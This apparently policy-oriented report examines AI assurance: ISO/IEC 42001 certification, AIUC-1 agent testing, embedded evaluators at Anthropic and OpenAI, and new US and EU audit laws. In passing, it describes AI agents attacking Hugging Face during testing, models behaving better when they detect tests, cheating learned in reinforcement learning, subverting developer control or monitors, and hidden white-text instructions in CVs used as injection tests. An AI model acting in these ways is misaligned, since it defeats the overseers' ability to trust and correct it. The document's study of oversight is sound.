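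Savini replies that ISO/IEC 42001 exists to protect the people whom AI affects, rather than the company that uses it, and that auditors concentrate on the AI systems inside the management system. Good management can prevent some harm, for example where nobody would otherwise retest the tool after an update or read complaints about it. The certified provider in the example at least knew about the gap, and a regulator could find out who had accepted it. Audit teams must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. This defence is good where the danger is carelessness, but much weaker where a company knows about a problem and has set itself an easy target.

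### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies check certifiers against both. The first AI certificates predate ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers can still sell certificates without accreditation, so buyers should check that a certificate names an accreditation body as well as the certifier.

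Impartiality rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't do their internal audits either, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". If it has done a company's internal audits, the accepted remedy is to wait two years before certifying that company. The same two-year wait applies to individual auditors who have advised the client. Certifiers may teach public courses, but only with generic material. They also can't suggest that certification will be quicker or cheaper for companies that hire a particular consultant.

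These rules would stop an auditor from preparing a client and then judging the result, as some firms did in New York. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, agrees the dates in advance, and can object to individual auditors for a valid reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates who controls the auditor. They add that an auditor whose AI tools share the client's blind spots may miss the same faults, however independent it is in other ways.

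Accreditation bodies face commercial pressure too. ISMS-AC's annual report, *2025年度事業報告書* (2026), lists competition from accreditation bodies that operate worldwide among the year's difficulties. BSI, a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. A certifier that can choose among several accreditation bodies could in principle favour the least demanding one. The main safeguard is peer review. For example, ISMS-AC took part in an evaluation of Canada's accreditation body in autumn 2025.

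### How many certificates there are

The usual source for such figures is the ISO Survey, which counts certificates from accredited certifiers. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces its results for 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The survey found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, up from 47,291 a year earlier. Certificates for workplace safety almost tripled over the same year. These increases more likely reflect changes in which certifiers reported their data than a sudden rise in audits.

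For ISO/IEC 42001, there are only fragments:

- NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) gives the estimate of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. NovelVista sells training courses in the standard and attributes the number only to "industry compilations".
- DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, according to Savini.
- In Japan, certifiers accredited by ISMS-AC had certified four organisations by 31 March 2026, against 8,470 for information security. ISMS-AC had accredited its first two AI certifiers only that January, and its count leaves out certifiers that rely on foreign accreditation.
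- The consultancy BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations certified, as Explore Agentic (2026), a website about AI agents, reports.

We can't add these numbers together, because the same certificate may be counted in more than one of them. They are consistent with a total in the low hundreds, but the true figure could easily be double that. Sources also disagree about which company was certified first. DNV names the IT company Cognizant, in December 2024, and Explore Agentic names KPMG Australia. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) names Anthropic, in January 2025, although Amazon's cloud business had announced its certificate two months earlier.

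Certification is rare, whatever the exact number. In 2025, 20% of enterprises in the EU used AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, EVS. A few hundred certificates worldwide would cover a tiny fraction of those enterprises. The number of certifiers is growing, but from a low base. The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

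### What the developers' certificates cover

Several well-known AI companies hold a certificate, but often for only part of what they do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists four services as covered. The Japanese IT company NTT DATA obtained a certificate in November 2025 for a single generative AI product, according to a talk by its head of technology governance (伏田, 2026, *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介*). The Danish company Auditdata has one that covers how it uses AI in its own work (Auditdata, 2026).

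| Company | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| IBM | Its Granite models |
| NTT DATA | LITRON Generative Assistant |
| Auditdata | Using AI to develop and run software, in consulting and in internal processes |

Companies often certify one product first and add others later, so a narrow scope isn't necessarily meant to mislead. But buyers need to read the scope to know what a certificate covers. If the CV-scoring tool ran on a model rented through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS certificate would cover Amazon's management of Bedrock but not the tool provider's scoring of nurses. Going by its wording, Auditdata's certificate covers AI as a tool for its staff, so it gives customers little information about any AI in the products they buy.

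The results are usually even less informative than the scope. AWS reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had ended with "no findings". Without the audit report, customers can't tell which records the auditors sampled or what they asked.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025. To earn a certificate, a company must pass a review of its procedures, and its agent must pass technical tests. Testers might try to make the agent leak personal data, invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a document. The certificate lasts a year, and testers repeat the tests at least every quarter. The start-up also arranges insurance for certified agents, so an insurer bears part of the loss if one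 fails.

For a hiring agent that rejects applicants by itself, testers could submit several hundred CVs with hidden instructions in white text and count how often the instructions worked. They would repeat the tests on a new version of the agent within three months, whereas an ISO auditor might not return for a year and might never run the agent.

Insurance is attractive because someone other than the customer loses money if the tests are too easy. An ordinary certifier has less at stake. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to carry liability cover, but only for damage resulting from a client's failure to meet the standard's organisational requirements. The requirement explicitly excludes product liability.

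However, insurers care about losses that somebody can claim for. A nurse who never learns why the agent rejected her will not make a claim, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a test of sex bias. An insurer can also protect itself without making the agent safer, by charging more, capping its payments or excluding certain harms. Some insurers have asked regulators about excluding AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly. They also suggest that government contracts require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI. Two of the paper's authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, which would benefit from such a requirement.

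### Empty certificates, and the record of older standards

Most of what we know about certificates without real checks comes from older schemes. The clearest case is TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder each year. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the seal was too easy to get.

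Certificates can also be forged. IAF (2024), then the world association of accreditation bodies, expected its online database to make fraudulent certificates too difficult to use by 2025. A database can expose a forged certificate, but it can't show that a genuine one was issued after a careless audit. Companies can also let their management systems decay after they are certified. In December 2025, Japanese users of the information-security standard held a seminar on how to stop it from becoming an empty formality.

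Studies of certified firms are more encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) covered nearly 1,000 Californian companies and matched those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and employees' earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) covered more than 3,000 American facilities with large air emissions. Those certified against the environmental standard ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for past emissions and for the kind of facility that chooses to get certified.

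Better-run firms may still be more likely to seek certification, whatever a study adjusts for. The pollution result is more relevant to AI because it concerns harm to outsiders rather than the firm's own success. But the facilities in that study were already subject to the US Clean Air Act, and regulators kept records of their emissions. The provider of a hiring tool usually has no comparable outside measure of how many good applicants the tool turns away, so managers may not notice the harm their procedures are supposed to reduce.

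## On what terms do outsiders examine the most capable models?

Outsiders examine the most capable models largely on terms that the developers set. A frontier developer usually decides whom to invite, what to show them and how much of their evidence the public may read. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit **embedded evaluators**, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, almost the same access as its own risk team. OpenAI agreed to narrower projects with METR and three other organisations. These assessors see far more than most outsiders did a year earlier, but both companies kept the right to withhold confidential evidence from the published reports.

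### Testing from the outside

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. This is black-box access, which lets an assessor send a model questions and read the answers but not inspect its internal workings. An assessor can learn a good deal this way, for example that a model will explain how to break into a computer network if the user phrases the request as fiction. But the assessor can't tell from the answers how the developer trained the model, or whether the developer's own staff found something worse and left it out of their report.

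Some developers shared private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. These developers could strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessor published. Readers of a favourable report might not know how long the assessor had worked or which questions the contract had ruled out. Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice of the time at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

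Outside tests also tended to be done on the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, sets out the problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers use new models internally long before releasing them, and a model with the wrong goals could do damage in that period, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

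Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had something to gain. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, because a test in the week before release can't detect what a model did during training three months earlier unless somebody kept the records and lets the assessor read them.

### Government testers

Government institutes have had better access than most outsiders, but they too have needed the companies' consent. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model before release for biological knowledge, hacking ability, software development skill and the strength of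 its safeguards. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is the AI Security Institute.

Taxpayers fund government testers, so the testers don't rely on developers for money, but they do rely on them for access to models. In June 2026 the White House issued an order on sharing models with the government before release, but it left the sharing voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can therefore decline to share its model, or share it too late for much testing.

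### How evaluators came to work inside the companies

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems during testing. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that attack as one of two reasons to slow AI development. The other was that AI had begun to speed up work on its successors.

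Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, starting with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day.

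The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
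2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that fixes happen.

The third layer is much weaker than Amodei's proposal, because an outside firm could fill that role without embedding anyone, by visiting once a year and reading what the company gives it. The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

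The choice of assessor is another weak point. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if signatories had to hire accredited assessors. The question is still fair, because no body yet accredits the people who examine frontier developers, as accreditation bodies do for certifiers of AI management systems.

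### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the six team members have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are acceptably safe.

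Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it wants outsiders to study the private material and publish reasoned conclusions. It thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is working with the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

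METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR could therefore tell the public that a risk is high but have to leave out the non-public facts that led it to think so. News reports tended to stress one term or the other. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises the lack of a veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) leads with the redactions.

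#### The November report and its redactions

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold.

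METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

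Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would like to know exactly how AI makes research faster. But on this subject the same reason could justify redacting almost any informative fact. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and nobody outside can check.

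METR read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which gave it information that black-box testing could not. The public version was not false, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. It said that AI had significantly sped up Anthropic's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

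METR published a separate verdict on that part of Anthropic's case the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR identified every redaction important to its review, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

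### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has its own subject, and none has general access. Each receives what OpenAI thinks its subject requires, which may include saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

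| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is under preliminary agreement |
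| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

METR's first study was about reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

The four projects are not equally independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience and will use the results to improve their models. In the Frontier Model Forum's vocabulary, that is closer to supplementation than to a third-party check. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be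 a sign of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

Apollo's project is the easiest to judge as an audit, because it starts from four claims that could prove false. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has worked with OpenAI before, including on training methods meant to prevent subversion. That experience should help Apollo find faults, but it will be examining a company whose safety methods it has helped to test.

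#### What the assessors may publish

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and desks. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with the raw text of the models' reasoning and many records from past training and testing. The team can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

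Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction excludes the kind of finding that Apollo considers most important, since some of the worst risks may arise before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model routinely deceived its testers, it couldn't include this in the public report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions.

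Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring program was switched off for a week in October, for example, Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule can keep Apollo from publishing claims that may be mistaken or gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that is most useful when the company would rather not provide it.

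OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also has the right to explain the limits of its own work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the agreement.

### The two arrangements compared

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff at Transluce |
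| Who pays? | METR is a nonprofit that raises donations; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic's commitment covers safety practices, incidents and training | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic, close to the level of its own risk team | OpenAI, project by project |
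| Who controls publication? | METR writes the conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | The assessors write the reports; OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement is broader and has already led to a critical public report. OpenAI's had barely begun by early December 2026, so only its terms can be judged. Both companies still hold the power on the first and fourth questions.

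OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But Altman had separately promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from the September pledge. He adds that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

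In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what concerns employees discuss with each other. Von Arx argues that staff are valuable because they tell assessors what they have missed. Even an assessor with generous access to files can't ask for the right one without knowing that a problem exists.

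OpenAI replied that it expects these relationships to deepen and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI's answers are reasonable for first pilots that last a few weeks or months, but they would be much less reasonable if later agreements had the same limits.

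### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

Before the Anthropic arrangement started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it faced the independence rules for accountants, which treat close personal relationships as conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers to discount a report, but it doesn't remove the ties. But most people who understand frontier models well enough to examine them come from a small professional world, so a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer might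 leave few competent assessors.

METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In May 2026, five months before anyone moved into Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

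In both this review and the one in November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a captured assessor usually wouldn't do, but agreed that the risk was low. A harder test of METR's independence will come if it thinks a model is too dangerous to use or release and Anthropic disagrees.

The complaint that there are too few examiners is harder to answer. Six people are examining a company that has recruited thousands, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI as well. The six can investigate one or two questions in depth, as they did with research speed, but they can't watch all of training. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, which reduces the load a little.

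Gyges is also right that the comparison with bank supervisors fails because METR lacks their authority. A supervisor's power comes from the law, and a bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, although doing so after such a public commitment would be embarrassing. Amodei seems to accept that goodwill is not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

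### Access without evidence

Even complete access to a model would not determine what an assessor should conclude. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR team that access matters, but so do the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat.

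Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The science of how AI might escape human control is very young, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't usually make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove wrong. Embedded evaluators often lack shared rules like those an accountant checks figures against, so they must first decide what would count as evidence.

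If that is correct, redactions do more harm here than they would in accounting, because other researchers need to see the evidence to debate what it means and work out standards. Developers reply that some details would help competitors or attackers. That justifies withholding a training method or a security flaw, but it is a weaker reason to withhold, say, how often a model misbehaved. Apollo's four claims are a step in the direction Cotra wants, because Apollo used them to state in advance what would count against OpenAI.

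### The developers without embedded evaluators

By signing the Accord, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to use an external auditor or evaluator, but none appears to have announced an embedded programme by early December 2026. Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, did not sign. The public can compare what Anthropic and OpenAI allow because the assessors negotiated the right to describe their terms of access. No comparable account exists of what outsiders may see at the other companies.

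## What will the new laws on audits of frontier developers require?

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such duty in any US state. The auditor will check whether a company obeys the state's act and follows its own safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. California has decided to regulate auditors without making anyone hire one. In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside testing of the most powerful models, with two exceptions. Two proposals in Congress would go further than the Illinois act, but neither has become law.

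### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The act requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need an audit. According to the law firm FMG, the act covers a company even if only part of its activity takes place in Illinois, so having its headquarters elsewhere doesn't exempt it.

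The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A start-up that first passed $500 million in revenue during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to hire an auditor from that spring. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It does not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns large fees from a developer for other work could also audit it. The act also doesn't limit how many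 years a developer can keep the same auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for files that would help a thief copy a model, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

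The audit report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make them work
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it saw
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

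Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

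State officials don't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can ask for access, but that too is subject to redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

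A company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a bad audit report does not stop a company from selling its model. The main pressure on a developer may therefore come from customers, investors and journalists who read the report.

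### A safety framework that the developer writes itself

The audit required by the Illinois act covers only section 10, which deals with the safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally, and misleading statements. It does not cover the deadlines for reporting incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, describes the audit slightly more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

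The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the use of third parties to assess risks. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify the precautions.

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model answers 90% of the questions on a test of virology expertise. Its new model scores 85%, and the company releases it with the ordinary safeguards. The auditor confirms that staff ran the test, recorded the score and followed the framework, so the company passes. Even if virologists think a score of 60% is already dangerous, the act does not require the auditor to say so. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to help ensure compliance, not choose a better threshold. A certificate for an AI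 management system has the same limit.

The audit could still reveal a lot. Developers have published safety frameworks for years, but in Illinois breaking one will become a violation of the act. A company could relax its framework before the auditor arrives, but it would have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Section 10 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor with the full documents could compare a developer's public statements with what it wrote privately, as METR did with Anthropic's account of how fast AI was speeding up its research.

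The act also covers unreleased models. The framework must address risks from internal use, such as a model evading its developer's oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The Illinois auditor can examine how the company handles such models, although the developer may be able to redact much of what the auditor writes about them. OpenAI's embedded evaluators at Transluce, by comparison, can't publish results about internal-only models.

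### California regulates the auditors

A 2025 California law, SB 53, already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to improve the supply of people who can verify such claims.

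SB 813 creates an official status for auditors, that of independent verification organization (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending or removing one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs enough experts and manages its conflicts of interest. Applicants must also explain the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A developer can pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the IVO can't depend on the developer operationally or let the fee depend on the findings.

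The law states explicitly that nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still hire an IVO because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its findings about any company.

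According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law included a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither the commission nor the standard. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The second law, AB 1405, is more like an ordinary business registration scheme. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

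Registered auditors can't do an audit if they have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Auditors who hope to join the company soon after the audit have a reason to be lenient, so the change removed a useful safeguard.

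Under one law, registration will identify auditors and give the state a way to punish misconduct. Under the other, IVO status is supposed to show that an auditor is competent. Auditors will need to register to do covered work in California, but they won't need IVO status. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors, not developers, who can still refuse an audit.

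Other states are more cautious. Connecticut enacted a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, after legislators dropped a plan to license them. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let IVOs apply for a voluntary licence, which the attorney general could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

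### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models focus on testing the model rather than auditing the company. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, is in that category. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

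A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. The company can skip the external tests if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it looked for evaluators early enough and found none suitable, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

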